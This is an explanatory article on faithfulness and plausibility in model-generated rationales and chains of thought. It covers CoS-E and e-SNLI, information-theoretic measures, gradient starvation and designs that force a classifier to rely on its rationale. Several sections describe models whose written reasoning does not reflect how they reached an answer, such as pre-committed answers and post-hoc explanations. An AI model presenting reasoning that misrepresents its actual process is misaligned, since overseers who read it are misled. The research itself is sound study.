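# When a classifier can ignore the rationale it is given: faithfulness and plausibility in model-generated explanations

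## What it means for a classifier to use a rationale

In machine learning, a rationale is text that a model generates to give the reasons for an answer. In some systems, a generator writes the rationale and a classifier then chooses the answer, with or without seeing the original question. In others, one language model does both. A capable classifier can often work out the answer from the question alone, and would then give that answer whatever the rationale contained. Yet a judge or doctor who reads the rationale will usually assume the answer was based on it. This problem arose with the question-answering systems of about 2018 to 2020, and has since arisen with chains of thought, the reasoning text that large language models write before they answer.

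CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, includes the question "While eating a hamburger with friends, what are people trying to do?" The choices are "have fun", "tasty" and "indigestion". A human annotator who knew the right answer, "have fun", gave this reason: "Usually a hamburger with friends indicates a good time." If a classifier receives the question, the choices and that reason, and answers "have fun", its answer doesn't show whether the reason determined its choice. It might have chosen "have fun" anyway, since "tasty" is not something people try to do and hardly anyone tries to get indigestion.

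### Two datasets

The hamburger rationale comes from Common Sense Explanations (CoS-E), a dataset that Rajani, McCann and colleagues (2019) collected from crowdworkers for *Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning*. Each worker saw a question, its choices and the correct answer, highlighted the words in the question that mattered, and wrote a short justification. Version 1.0 has three choices per question and 7,610 training examples; version 1.11 has five choices and 9,741. The quality of the rationales is uneven. In *Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form Rationales*, Sun, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022) sorted the 1,221 development rationales of version 1.11 by hand and found that 88.45% added no background knowledge. One reads, in full, "This word is most relevant". Many also give away the answer, which is called label leakage. A later dataset, ECQA, has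 longer rationales for the same kind of question, including arguments against the wrong choices.

The other dataset, e-SNLI, concerns whether one sentence follows from another. Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018) built it by adding human explanations to an existing collection of 570,000 sentence pairs, each labeled entailment, contradiction or neutral. In one pair, the premise describes a child laughing in a swing with a woman behind her, and the hypothesis describes a young mother playing with her daughter. The label is neutral, and the explanation is "Child does not imply daughter and woman does not imply mother." Camburu and colleagues asked for explanations that would make sense without the sentence pair, and a network that received only the human explanation recovered the label 96.83% of the time. CoS-E rationales depend much more on their questions, so a result from one dataset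 may well not carry over to the other.

### Four arrangements

The strictest design gives the classifier the rationale and withholds the question, so the classifier cannot bypass the rationale by answering from the question. Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020), in *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, built such pipelines from T5, a text-to-text language model, with one step from input to rationale (I→R) and another from rationale to output (R→O). On CoS-E, however, the classifier must still receive the answer choices, and a model with some stored knowledge may favour "have fun" over "indigestion" even without the rationale. The generator may also have to select an answer implicitly in order to write a rationale for it, in which case the answer is chosen before the rationale is written.

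Withholding the question also lowers accuracy. The rationale "Usually a hamburger with friends indicates a good time" complements a question that the classifier no longer has. When Wiegreffe and colleagues added the input back to human rationales, accuracy rose from 84.84% to 90.42% on CoS-E 1.0 and from 68.63% to 80.84% on version 1.11, but only from 97.67% to 98.72% on e-SNLI. Some rationales are ambiguous even when correct. Camburu and colleagues point out that "A woman is a person" can support entailment for one pair of sentences and contradiction for another.

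The obvious fix is to give the classifier both the input and the rationale. Rajani and colleagues did this with BERT, a 2018 language model, by joining the question, the generated rationale and each answer choice into one sequence. But Latcinnik and Berant (2020), in *Explaining Question Answering Models through Text Generation*, note that a strong classifier, such as a second copy of the generator's own language model, can answer the question directly and ignore the generated text.

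A joint model uses one network to produce both the answer and the rationale. In Camburu and colleagues' version, a classifier first predicts the label, and a decoder then writes an explanation based on that label. The label cannot depend on the explanation because it is predicted first. The model reached 83.96% accuracy, practically the same as the 84.01% of a model that wrote no explanations. Yet in a sample of 100 test cases, only 34.68% of the explanations for correctly labeled cases were correct. Wiegreffe and colleagues add that a large joint model could learn to label and to imitate human rationales equally well without using any shared information for the two tasks.

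The fourth arrangement is the chain of thought, in which a language model writes its reasoning and then the answer, with the question still in its context. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, draw one path through such a model from prompt to reasoning to answer, and a shortcut from prompt straight to answer. Because the shortcut is open, the model can bypass its reasoning here too. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) calls an answer that the model has determined before the reasoning begins a "pre-committed answer". Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, describe a subtler case, in which a model miscalculates the long side of a triangle as 16 but a few lines later adds up the perimeter with the correct value, 13, so some of the work took place outside the written steps.

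The shortcut is more useful for some problems than others. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025) stress in *State over Tokens* that a language model does a limited amount of computation for each word it produces, and that only the words carry results forward. A model may therefore be unable to do a long calculation without the text, but it can almost certainly answer the hamburger question without it.

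### Plausibility and faithfulness

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, give the definitions that most later work follows. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process that led the model to its prediction. They treat faithfulness as a matter of degree because, they argue, any explanation simplifies what it explains, so every method would fail a strict yes-or-no standard.

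Human ratings can measure only plausibility. A rater who reads that a hamburger with friends indicates a good time can judge whether this is a good reason to answer "have fun", but cannot see whether the classifier used it. Jacovi and Goldberg note that people who already understood the model would not need the explanation. Measuring whether explanations make users more accurate does not test faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and would make better decisions, even though the highlights reveal nothing about how the system decides.

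There is some direct evidence that readers cannot tell from a rationale's text whether a model used it. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) took the reasoning that two models wrote for easy arithmetic problems, removed one sentence at a time, and recorded which removals changed a later sentence. They then asked 80 people, all with degrees, to pick which of four sentences had influenced a later one. The participants were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The test concerns links between steps, not the link from reasoning to answer, and some of the influential sentences were filler like "let me break this down", which readers would be unlikely to choose. Even so, the result gives little reason to think that readers can judge use from the text.

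Language models are unusually good at producing plausible explanations. In *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024) attribute this to training on a vast range of human writing and then on human feedback, both of which favour text that resembles human reasoning. Human explanations are not a safe standard of comparison either. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) cites experiments in which participants gave convincing reasons for choices that the experimenters had covertly manipulated. Researchers often assume that a model's stated reasoning is faithful. Barez and colleagues used a language model to classify 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought, and found that the central claims of 217 depended on the reasoning being a true account of the model's computation.

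### Describing the decision and causing it

"Faithful" can still mean two things. *The Probabilities Also Matter* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes whether an explanation reflects how the model decides, which it calls explanatory faithfulness, from whether the prediction causally depends on the generated text. Plainer names for these are descriptive and causal faithfulness. A rationale can be causally faithful only if it comes before the answer, but it can be descriptively faithful in either position.

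A rationale can name a word that changed the answer without itself affecting the answer, as in one example from Siegel and colleagues. Llama 2 70B, a language model from Meta, read that four horses were pulling a carriage and had to judge the hypothesis that the horses were scrawny. It gave "neutral" a probability of 75%. After the researchers inserted the word "joyous" before "horses", it gave "contradiction" a probability of 94.4%, then explained that the horses were joyous and so not scrawny. Because the explanation came after the answer, it cannot have caused it. A single mention of an influential word is weak evidence, since a model that repeats its whole input will mention every word. Siegel and colleagues therefore measured whether words with a larger effect are mentioned more often. When Llama 2 70B answered before explaining, the correlation was 0.411 on e-SNLI and 0.083 on ECQA,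 where the rationales repeat much of the question.

Conversely, written steps can be necessary to a result and still describe it falsely. *State over Tokens* uses the example of the Catalan numbers (1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42), a sequence in which a program computes each term from the earlier ones. The program needs every earlier number to compute 42, but the list does not reveal the rule. Another program could add ten to each number as it writes, giving 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52, and subtract ten whenever it reads. It would still need every number it had written, even though all of them would be wrong.

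Siegel and colleagues give two reasons to measure the two properties separately. As models improve, they can solve more tasks without written reasoning, which makes it hard to ensure that their answers causally depend on it. Dependence alone also does not make a text informative, because a model may come to use words in ways that people do not. Barez and colleagues require both properties and more: each step must matter to the conclusion, the conclusion must depend on the steps, the text must disclose every critical factor, and the reasoning should be sound. They relax the last requirement because a model can faithfully report bad reasoning.

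### Reliance, benefit and dependence on content

Someone who builds or audits one of these systems has three further questions to keep apart. The first concerns reliance: how far does a trained classifier's answer, or its confidence, change when the rationale changes? For a question q, an answer a, a rationale r and an altered rationale r′, one simple measure is the difference

p(a | q, r) − p(a | q, r′).

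If replacing the original rationale with a sentence about stomach trouble lowers the probability of "have fun" from 0.95 to 0.93, the classifier relies on the rationale only slightly. A drop to 0.40 would mean it relies on the rationale heavily.

A rationale can match an answer well even if the classifier did not rely on it. Jia and colleagues define three properties of a chain of thought C, given a prompt P and an answer A. The chain is sufficient if little uncertainty about the answer remains once the chain is known, meaning the entropy H(A | C) is low. It is complete if the prompt then adds almost no information about the answer, meaning the mutual information I(P; A | C) is close to zero. It is necessary if changing C changes A. These properties are logically independent, and necessity cannot be determined from a transcript; someone has to alter the chain and observe the answer. The annotator's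 hamburger sentence is close to sufficient, since a "good time" fits only one of the choices, but it would be just as sufficient if the classifier had ignored it. *RFEval* (2026) likewise tests whether reasoning and answer are consistent separately from whether one influences the other, and requires both.

Benefit is the accuracy gained over a classifier trained without rationales. It compares two systems over a whole test set, whereas reliance is a property of one system. In experiments by Rajani and colleagues, generated rationales raised BERT's development accuracy on three-choice questions from 63.8% to 72.6%, but lowered its accuracy on the five-choice test set slightly, from 56.7% to 55.7%. When the researchers rewrote the rationales for 50 random examples to be misleading, accuracy fell from 60% to 30%, well below the 50% of a classifier without rationales. This suggests that a classifier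 can rely on rationales without benefiting from them, but does not quite establish it, because the sample is small and the rewriting was a separate experiment from the five-choice test. The classifier also did not always follow the rationale. When one generated rationale stated that a dresser drawer is the only place to store linens, the classifier still did not choose "dresser drawers".

A classifier can benefit from training on rationales without relying on one at test time. When Rajani and colleagues trained BERT with human rationales and tested it without them, accuracy on the five-choice questions still improved from 56.7% to 58.2%.

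A classifier's answer could depend on the rationale's meaning, or only on its wording or a label it reveals. Three hypothetical classifiers could handle the hamburger item differently. The first answers from the question alone. The second picks any choice whose words appear in the rationale, and otherwise answers from the question. The third bases its answer on the reason given in the rationale.

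| Rationale supplied | Question-only classifier | Word-matching classifier | Reason-following classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usually a hamburger with friends indicates a good time. | have fun | have fun | have fun |
| Greasy meat often upsets the stomach. | have fun | have fun | indigestion |
| Nobody meets friends for the sake of indigestion. | have fun | indigestion | have fun |

All three classifiers answer correctly with the original rationale, so accuracy does not distinguish them. If each would also answer "have fun" with no rationale, the rationale does not improve any of their answers on this item. The word-matching classifier relies on its rationale, but only by reacting to the word "indigestion", even though the sentence argues against indigestion. Only the reason-following classifier depends on what the rationale means, so it answers this item incorrectly when given a bad reason.

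Withholding the question from a classifier does not guarantee that it uses the content of the rationale. In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), Jacovi and Goldberg studied systems in which a selector highlights part of a text and a classifier receives only the highlighted words. The selector could in principle signal its own decision through the position or number of the highlights. To test for such a signal, they trained another network on the pattern of highlights with the words removed. On a news dataset with four topics, this network matched the original system's decision 35% to 42% of the time, depending on the system, compared with 25% by chance. As Jacovi and Goldberg say, this does not prove that the classifiers used the pattern, but the design did not prevent it.

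## Why a strong classifier can ignore a rationale

Training usually rewards a classifier for right answers and for nothing else. Latcinnik and Berant trained a generator and a classifier together to maximize the expected value of

log p(a* | q, ĉ),

where q is the question, a* the correct answer and ĉ the text that the generator writes. Two classifiers that give a* the same probability receive the same score, even if one works from ĉ and the other from q alone. Suppose that the generator and the classifier start as copies of one language model. Latcinnik and Berant argue that the classifier then has no incentive to use the text, since it can extract the same knowledge from its own weights. Whatever the generator has stored about eating hamburgers with friends, the classifier has stored too. In their own experiment, a strong classifier trained in this way was exactly as accurate after they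 blanked out the generated text.

A classifier with less knowledge can fail differently. Latcinnik and Berant add that, if it has enough capacity, it can learn arbitrary uses of words jointly with the generator. Its answer then depends on the text, but the text no longer means what a reader takes it to mean. The training objective does not penalize this either.

### What a generated rationale can add

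"The same knowledge" is a loose phrase, and information theory can make it more precise. Let X be the input, Y the correct answer and E the rationale. If the generator sees only X, then for any given X the rationale varies only with the generator's random choices, which have nothing to do with Y. In symbols, p(e | x, y) = p(e | x), and therefore

I(Y; E | X) = H(Y | X) − H(Y | X, E) = 0.

H is again entropy, here in bits, and the rationale does not reduce it. The generator's stored knowledge makes no difference, because Shannon's measure is defined for a reader who can compute any function of X, including the generator's own. The result fails if the generator has information besides X, such as a search result. It also fails for human rationales like those in CoS-E, whose writers already knew the correct answer.

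A rationale can be useful even when it adds no Shannon information. For example, suppose the question is "Is 8,633 a prime number?" and the rationale is "8,633 is 89 times 97." The number alone determines the answer, so the rationale adds nothing in Shannon's sense. But a classifier that can multiply but not factor goes from guessing to near certainty when it sees the rationale.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define a measure that allows for such limits. It starts from a predictive family V, the set of functions that the predictor may use. Each function f turns an observation x into probabilities f[x](y) for the possible answers. The V-entropy is the lowest average loss that any function in the family achieves:

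H_V(Y | X) = inf over f in V of E[−log f[x](y)].

Xu and colleagues illustrate the difference with encrypted messages. A coded message and its plain text contain the same Shannon information about an opponent's plans, but anyone without unlimited computing power can predict far more from the plain text. Decryption therefore creates usable information, even though processing a message cannot add Shannon information. A generator that works something out and writes it down can likewise create usable information for a weaker classifier.

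The definition includes a condition called optional ignorance. For any prediction that a function in the family can make, the family must also contain a function that makes that prediction whatever the observation. Neural networks usually meet this condition because the weights on an input can be set to zero. The condition ensures that extra input never makes the best achievable prediction worse. It also means that a classifier given both a question and a rationale can always bypass the rationale and predict from the question alone.

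To measure what a rationale adds to the question, one needs the conditional version, which Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, worked out for the study of neural representations:

I_V(E → Y | X) = H_V(Y | X) − H_V(Y | X, E).

They prove that this quantity is never negative. If V contains every function, it equals Shannon's I(Y; E | X), which is zero when the rationale's generator sees only X. Such a rationale can therefore help only because the classifier is limited. The gain also cannot exceed H_V(Y | X), the classifier's uncertainty without the rationale, so a classifier that is almost certain of the answer from the question alone can gain almost nothing.

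But the gain does not always shrink as classifiers improve. A larger family never has a higher V-entropy, with or without the rationale, but the two entropies can fall by different amounts. For example, a classifier that cannot multiply gains nothing from the factors of 8,633. One that can multiply but not factor gains a great deal, and one that can factor gains nothing.

*REV* (Chen, Brahman and colleagues, 2022) applies conditional V-information to written rationales. It uses two evaluation models trained for this task, so its scores indicate how informative a rationale is to models of that kind. They do not show whether the classifier in a working system used the rationale. The definition of conditional V-information also refers to the best function in the model family, which training may not find.

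### Two classifiers and one rationale

The gain from a rationale depends on the classifier, as a yes/no example shows. In this example, "yes" and "no" are equally common, and the rationale supports the right answer 90% of the time. One classifier is right 60% of the time on its own, and the other 95%. Each is equally confident on every question and has accurate estimates of its own reliability and the rationale's. Its errors are independent of the rationale's. The expected results over 1,000 questions are as follows.

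| | 60% classifier | 95% classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier and rationale both right | 540 | 855 |
| Only the rationale right | 360 | 45 |
| Only the classifier right | 60 | 95 |
| Both wrong | 40 | 5 |
| Best accuracy with the rationale | 90% | 95% |
| Uncertainty without the rationale | 0.97 bits | 0.29 bits |
| Uncertainty with the rationale | 0.46 bits | 0.17 bits |

The weaker classifier disagrees with the rationale on 420 questions, and the rationale is right on 360 of them. The classifier should therefore follow the rationale whenever they disagree, which raises its accuracy to 90%. The stronger classifier disagrees with the rationale on 140 questions and is right on 95 of them, so it should never change its answer. It still gains 0.12 bits because the rationale affects its confidence, which rises from 95% to about 99% when they agree and falls to about 68% when they disagree.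 A test that counted only changed answers would not detect this reliance.

The general rule is short. Let c be the classifier's accuracy and g the share of rationales that support the right answer. When the two disagree, one of them must be right. The chance that only the classifier is right is c(1 − g), and the chance that only the rationale is right is (1 − c)g. The classifier should keep its answer if

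c(1 − g) > (1 − c)g.

The product cg cancels from both sides, which leaves c > g. The best rule is therefore to follow the more accurate source whenever the two disagree, which gives the pair the same accuracy as that source alone.

This holds even if the errors are not independent. If s is the share of questions on which both are wrong, the two chances become (1 − g) − s and (1 − c) − s, and s cancels in the comparison. But shared errors reduce what the 95% classifier can learn from the rationale. With independent errors, the rationale is wrong on 5 of the classifier's 50 mistakes. If its overall accuracy stayed at 90% but it were wrong on 25 of them, the gain would fall from 0.12 to 0.04 bits, and if it were wrong on all 50, to below 0.01 bits. A generator and a classifier built from the same language model probably share many errors, since they lack the same facts.

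Rationales can help a little more when a classifier is more certain of some answers than of others, as real classifiers are. Suppose the stronger classifier is 99% accurate on 900 questions and 59% accurate on the other 100, which still averages 95%. If the rationale supports the right answer 90% of the time on those 100 as well, a classifier that follows it only on those questions reaches 98.1% overall. But questions that are hard for the classifier are likely to be hard for the generator too. If the rationale also supports the right answer only 59% of the time on them, following it does not improve accuracy.

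### Easy cues leave little to learn from

The example assumes that the classifier's weights already reflect how reliable the rationale is. A classifier has to learn this from its errors during training, and a strong classifier soon makes few errors. The usual loss is −log p, where p is the probability the classifier gives to the correct answer. The gradient of this loss with respect to the correct answer's score has size 1 − p, and it determines how strongly an example changes the network's weights. At the start of training on a yes/no task, p is about 0.5, so the gradient is also about 0.5. Once the classifier has found a cue in the question that raises p to 0.99, the gradient from the same example is 0.01, fifty times smaller. Even if the rationale supports the same answer, little error remains from which the classifier could learn to use it.

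*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term "gradient starvation" for this effect, in a simplified model where one feature of a class is more frequent than another. The network learns the rarer feature more slowly because learning the frequent one has already removed most of the loss. Useful rationales may well be the rarer feature, since every CommonsenseQA item has a question but most CoS-E rationales add no background knowledge to it.

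*Gradient Starvation* (2020) gives a more general definition. Let s_i be the strength of feature i in the training data, and z_j the trained network's response to feature j. Feature i starves feature j if z_j falls as s_i² rises. The paper proves that this happens between two coupled features of unequal strength in a very wide network that separates two classes. In a small experiment, a network was trained to separate two groups of points on a plane. When no straight line could divide the groups, the network used both coordinates. When the points were shifted slightly, leaving a narrow gap between the groups, it used only the horizontal coordinate. Neither longer training nor several standard remedies made it use the vertical coordinate as well.

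These experiments did not involve rationales, so applying them here is an inference. *PINTO* (Wang, Chan and colleagues, 2022) describes a corresponding risk in question answering, where spurious correlations between a question and its answer choices can let a classifier reach the answer without the rationale. The hamburger question has such a cue, because its grammar alone rules out "tasty".

A classifier that relies on a strong cue and ignores weaker features may do well on an ordinary test set. *Gradient Starvation* acknowledges that ignoring weaker features can even prevent overfitting if the same cue works in the test data. The classifier does worse only on questions where the cue fails.

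Gradient starvation, in which learning an easy cue keeps a model from learning others, can also make a classifier rely too heavily on the rationale. Human explanations in e-SNLI nearly always reveal the label, so their wording is probably the easiest cue. A classifier trained on both the explanation and the original input might learn that wording and neglect the two sentences it is supposed to compare.

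### Strong decoders and unused latent variables

Researchers ran into a similar failure in variational autoencoders, or VAEs, before anyone built rationale pipelines. A VAE has an encoder, which turns a sentence x into a short numerical code z called a latent variable, and a decoder, which tries to reproduce x from z. Training maximizes

E[log p(x | z)] − KL(q(z | x) || p(z)).

The first term rewards accurate reproduction. The second penalizes information in z by measuring how far the encoder's distribution q(z | x) is from a fixed prior p(z). It is zero if z carries nothing about x.

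Bowman, Vilnis and colleagues (2015), in *Generating Sentences from a Continuous Space*, gave the decoder the preceding words of the sentence as well as z. The preceding words are enough to model text fairly well without z, and in nearly all of their first training runs the second term fell to zero, a failure now known as posterior collapse. Bowman and colleagues explain that the decoder first learns the "low hanging fruit", the patterns available from preceding words, after which little or no gradient passes between decoder and encoder. Even with two countermeasures, the VAE did slightly worse than a plain language model, with a loss of 101 against 100. Withholding the preceding words from both models weakened the decoder and made the latent variable useful. The VAE then had the lower loss, 125 against 135, and its information term rose from 2 to 15.

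There are two accounts of why this happens. He, Spokoyny and colleagues (2019), in *Lagging Inference Networks and Posterior Collapse in Variational Autoencoders*, attribute it to the course of training. The encoder improves too slowly at first, so the model gets stuck ignoring z, although better solutions that use z exist. They avoided the collapse without changing the objective by updating the encoder many times for each decoder update early in training. Chen, Kingma and colleagues (2016), in *Variational Lossy Autoencoder*, argue that even with perfect optimization, the model would ignore z if the decoder were powerful enough. Using z adds to the loss whenever the encoder is imprecise, so the best solution puts into z only what the decoder cannot model by itself. *Auxiliary Guided Autoregressive Variational Autoencoders* (2017) likewise concludes that a VAE will use its latent variables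 only if the decoder's capacity is sufficiently restricted.

The explanation based on the course of training applies more easily to rationales. A VAE's training objective penalizes the information in z, but an ordinary classifier's objective has no penalty for using a rationale. At the optimum, a classifier that can extract everything from the question would gain nothing from the rationale, whereas the 95% classifier in the example would do slightly better by using it. But if a classifier learns to answer from questions while the rationales are still poor, better rationales may later have little effect on it. A generator that learns only through the classifier, as in Latcinnik and Berant's design, would then receive almost no signal about what to write.

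### When written steps supply computation

A rationale can supply the results of extra computation as well as knowledge. Two copies of a language model with identical knowledge can do different amounts of computation. A model that writes a rationale runs once for each token (a word or part of a word) and can build on earlier tokens, whereas a classifier that answers immediately runs only once. Current language models are transformers, which have a fixed number of layers, so one run allows only a fixed number of sequential steps, however long the question is.

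Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) prove in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* that, without written steps, a transformer of fixed depth and numerical precision can solve only problems in AC⁰, a class that circuits of fixed depth can handle. With T written steps, it can solve any problem that a circuit with T gates can solve. One of their test tasks was to combine a series of rearrangements of five objects, where each result depends on the one before. On tasks of this kind, a few layers were enough when the transformer wrote out steps, but without them it needed a great many layers or failed.

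Other results support this. The survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) reports that essentially all known results place transformers without a chain of thought inside TC⁰, a somewhat larger class of fixed-depth circuits, and that a chain of thought takes them beyond it. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) proves that no fixed-depth transformer can always answer in one step on a task that requires following a chain, although a single-layer transformer that writes out the steps can. The proof assumes the widely believed but unproved conjecture that TC⁰ is smaller than the class NC¹.

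*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a limit on trained models. It defines a task's ceiling as the best accuracy that any fixed-depth circuit of reasonable size can reach. A transformer cannot exceed this ceiling, however it was trained, if its chain of thought is replaced with text that does not depend on the chain's content. One task in the paper amounts to finding which of 60 orientations an object ends up in after a series of rotations. For long series, the ceiling is chance, about 1.7%. Small transformers that wrote out each intermediate orientation were always right, even for 128 rotations, but their accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9% when filler, random tokens or a template replaced the written steps.

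Adding layers raised this limit but did not remove it. Among models trained to answer without written steps, accuracy collapsed at 16 rotations with two layers and at 64 with four, while models with eight layers were still 88.6% accurate at 64. V-information measures the information that a given set of functions, V, can use. If V is the set of functions the model can compute in one run, a chain of thought can take the model from guessing to certainty even though it adds no Shannon information to the question, much as decryption makes a message readable without adding to its content.

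Ordinary benchmarks show a similar split. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (Kurtulush, 2026) compared three models from 2024 with and without written reasoning. Written steps added 54 to 68 percentage points on two sets of mathematics problems, but only 0 to 4.6 points on two sets of mostly factual multiple-choice questions. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the gain was 68.0 points for a 7-billion-parameter model and 53.9 points for a 32-billion-parameter model, so the stronger model relied less on written steps but still relied on them. The small gains on factual questions are harder to interpret because some of the questions may have been in the training data. Programming results fitted neither pattern, as written steps lowered the smaller model's score by 28.7 points and raised the larger one's by 23.2.

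He and colleagues also tested four open reasoning models on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. Replacing the models' reasoning with filler lowered their accuracy by 52 to 60 percentage points. The ceiling of this benchmark is unknown, so the drop does not show what a model trained to answer directly could achieve. Shuffling the sentences of the reasoning changed accuracy by at most 4.5 points, since one of them usually stated the answer. The models had worked out the answer in the written steps, and in the final run they mostly had to find it there. The theorems do not require those steps to be readable or to describe the model's computation truthfully.

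The limit applies to a classifier that must answer immediately. A classifier that writes its own reasoning first can redo the calculation from the question and ignore the rationale it was given. A training objective that scores only the answer will not penalize this.

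## Designing the classifier so that it needs the rationale

The usual training objective does not penalize a classifier for ignoring its rationale, so a designer who wants the classifier to rely on the rationale has to restrict the classifier. The designer can hide the input, leaving the classifier only the rationale, or limit the classifier's knowledge so that the input alone is not enough. The generator can also write either one rationale per question or one for each possible answer.

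### What the classifier may see

Hiding the rest of the input gives the firmest guarantee that a classifier relies on the rationale. *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (Jain, Pinter and colleagues, 2020) does this for text classification with a system called FRESH, whose rationales are extracts from the input. One BERT model learns to classify full texts, and its gradients or attention weights give each word an importance score. A simple rule keeps the highest-scoring words or span, 10% to 30% of the text. A separate classifier then trains and runs on those words alone, so it cannot use any word the rule left out, however complex the classifier is. On film reviews, the F1 score (a measure of accuracy that balances two kinds of error) fell only from 0.95 with the full text to 0.94, but on single sentences it fell from 0.90 to 0.81.

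Jain and colleagues acknowledge that their method, FRESH, cannot readily explain why the system selected a snippet or how the classifier used it. *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models* (2021) treats this gap as a more serious problem. It describes a hypothetical system in which an unrestricted classifier reads the whole input and decides, a selector picks a snippet to suit the decision, and a final classifier learns to recover the decision from the snippet. The snippet does cause the final answer, but the unrestricted classifier made the real decision and is as opaque as before. A neural selector could learn this arrangement implicitly. FRESH comes close to having it by design, since a model trained on full texts supplies the importance scores.

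Camburu's thesis, *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020), applies the same restriction to generated rationales. One network writes an explanation of an e-SNLI sentence pair, and another predicts the label from the explanation alone. Wiegreffe and colleagues report 81.71% accuracy for this design and 83.96% for the joint model that predicts the label first. They then ran similar comparisons with T5 on both datasets. In the table, "rationale only" means the classifier did not see the question or sentence pair, though on CoS-E it still saw the answer choices.

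| What the classifier received | e-SNLI | CoS-E 1.0 | CoS-E 1.11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rationale and input | 98.72% | 90.42% | 80.84% |
| Human rationale only | 97.67% | 84.84% | 68.63% |
| Generated rationale only | 89.11% | 53.47% | 45.45% |
| Input only | 90.95% | 69.16% | 61.75% |

The rows for human rationales overstate how well the design works, because the writers knew the right answers. The last two rows are the useful comparison for someone choosing a system. Replacing the input with a generated rationale lowers the score by 1.8 points on e-SNLI and by about 16 on either version of CoS-E. Wiegreffe and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the self-contained style of e-SNLI explanations and partly to the amount of training data. e-SNLI has about 549,000 training examples for three labels, whereas CoS-E 1.11 has fewer training examples than distinct answer options.

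The generator in these pipelines was trained without answers. When Wiegreffe and colleagues gave the same classifier rationales from a joint model, which was trained on answers as well as rationales, accuracy on CoS-E 1.11 rose from 45.45% to 53.15%. They conclude that a generator must be trained on answers to produce good rationales. However, the joint model predicts its answer before generating the rationale, and its answers were right 55.61% of the time. The classifier may therefore have mostly been recovering the joint model's answer from the rationale.

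Restoring the input did not solve the problem. On CoS-E 1.11, a classifier trained on questions with human rationales scored 12.77 points lower when given the pipeline's generated rationales than a classifier that used no rationales. It could have ignored the rationales and answered from the question, but it had been trained on rationales written by people who knew the answer, and it apparently kept relying on rationales when they came from a much less reliable source.

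Hiding the input from the classifier reduces accuracy less when the generator is better. Yamaguchi and Nishida (2024), in *Explanation Bottleneck Models*, built image classifiers that first describe an image in words. Despite the name, the default classifier receives features of the image as well as the description. On ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, the classifier was 18.26% accurate when it saw only descriptions from BLIP, a fairly small captioning model, and 67.83% accurate when it also saw the image features. With descriptions from LLaVA, a larger model, the figures were 73.73% and 74.42%. *Learn from A Rationalist* (2026) reports a similar pattern for extracted rationales, with less capable base models losing more accuracy when the classifier is restricted to a small part of its input. A designer who rejected this approach because of the 2020 figures should probably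 test it again. High accuracy doesn't show that the descriptions give reasons, though, since a caption that only named the object would work just as well.

The same restriction can apply to a chain of thought. In *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling*, Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues (2024) trained a language model to read a question, write out its reasoning, and then answer from the reasoning alone. The training rewards reasoning that makes the correct answer more probable than the original model's reasoning did. Before training, when the model was given fifteen numbers to add, it listed them and stated a wrong total. After training, it wrote out correct running totals, which are enough to give the answer without the question.

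Viteri and colleagues compared this model with one that could still see the question when answering. Across five sets of problems, average accuracy was 66.6% with the question hidden and 70.2% with it visible. Most of the difference came from MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, where the scores were 55.5% and 68.7%. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, accuracy was slightly higher with the question hidden (79.9%) than with it visible (78.6%).

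The model might still work out an answer while reading the question and then write a chain that leads to it. Viteri and colleagues say their design ensures that the chain is sufficient for the answer, but not that it mirrors the model's internal computation. They argue that the model usually cannot solve the problem while reading it, so it has to reason in the chain. That is plausible for a sum of fifteen numbers, but much less so for a question about hamburgers. Jia and colleagues use a weaker restriction, blocking the path from prompt to answer only during training updates, so the deployed model can use that path again.

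### What the classifier may know

Latcinnik and Berant used a very simple classifier to make a stronger one rely on generated text. Their generator was a pretrained language model, XLNet in the main experiments, which read a CommonsenseQA question without its answer choices and produced a few words. It learned only from how well a classifier could answer using those words, with no human rationales to imitate. Choosing a discrete word blocks the gradient, so they used a standard approximation that passes actual words to the classifier but treats the choice as continuous when calculating the gradient.

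The simple classifier compares the generated words with each answer choice. It represents every word as a vector, called an embedding, and multiplies vectors to measure how similar the words are. If c is the generated text and a_i is an answer choice, the score is

s_i = (1 / (|c| |a_i|)) Σ_j Σ_k e_c^j · e_a^k,

where |c| and |a_i| are the numbers of words, e_c^j is the vector for word j of the text, and e_a^k is the vector for word k of the choice. The score is thus the average similarity over all pairs of words. A softmax function turns the scores into probabilities.

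Suppose the generator writes "party laugh" for the hamburger question. To score "have fun", the classifier compares "party" and "laugh" with "have" and with "fun". If the four similarities are 0.2, 1.4, 0 and 1.6, the score is their average, 0.8. If "tasty" scores 0.2 and "indigestion" scores 0, "have fun" gets a probability of 50%, "tasty" 27% and "indigestion" 22%.

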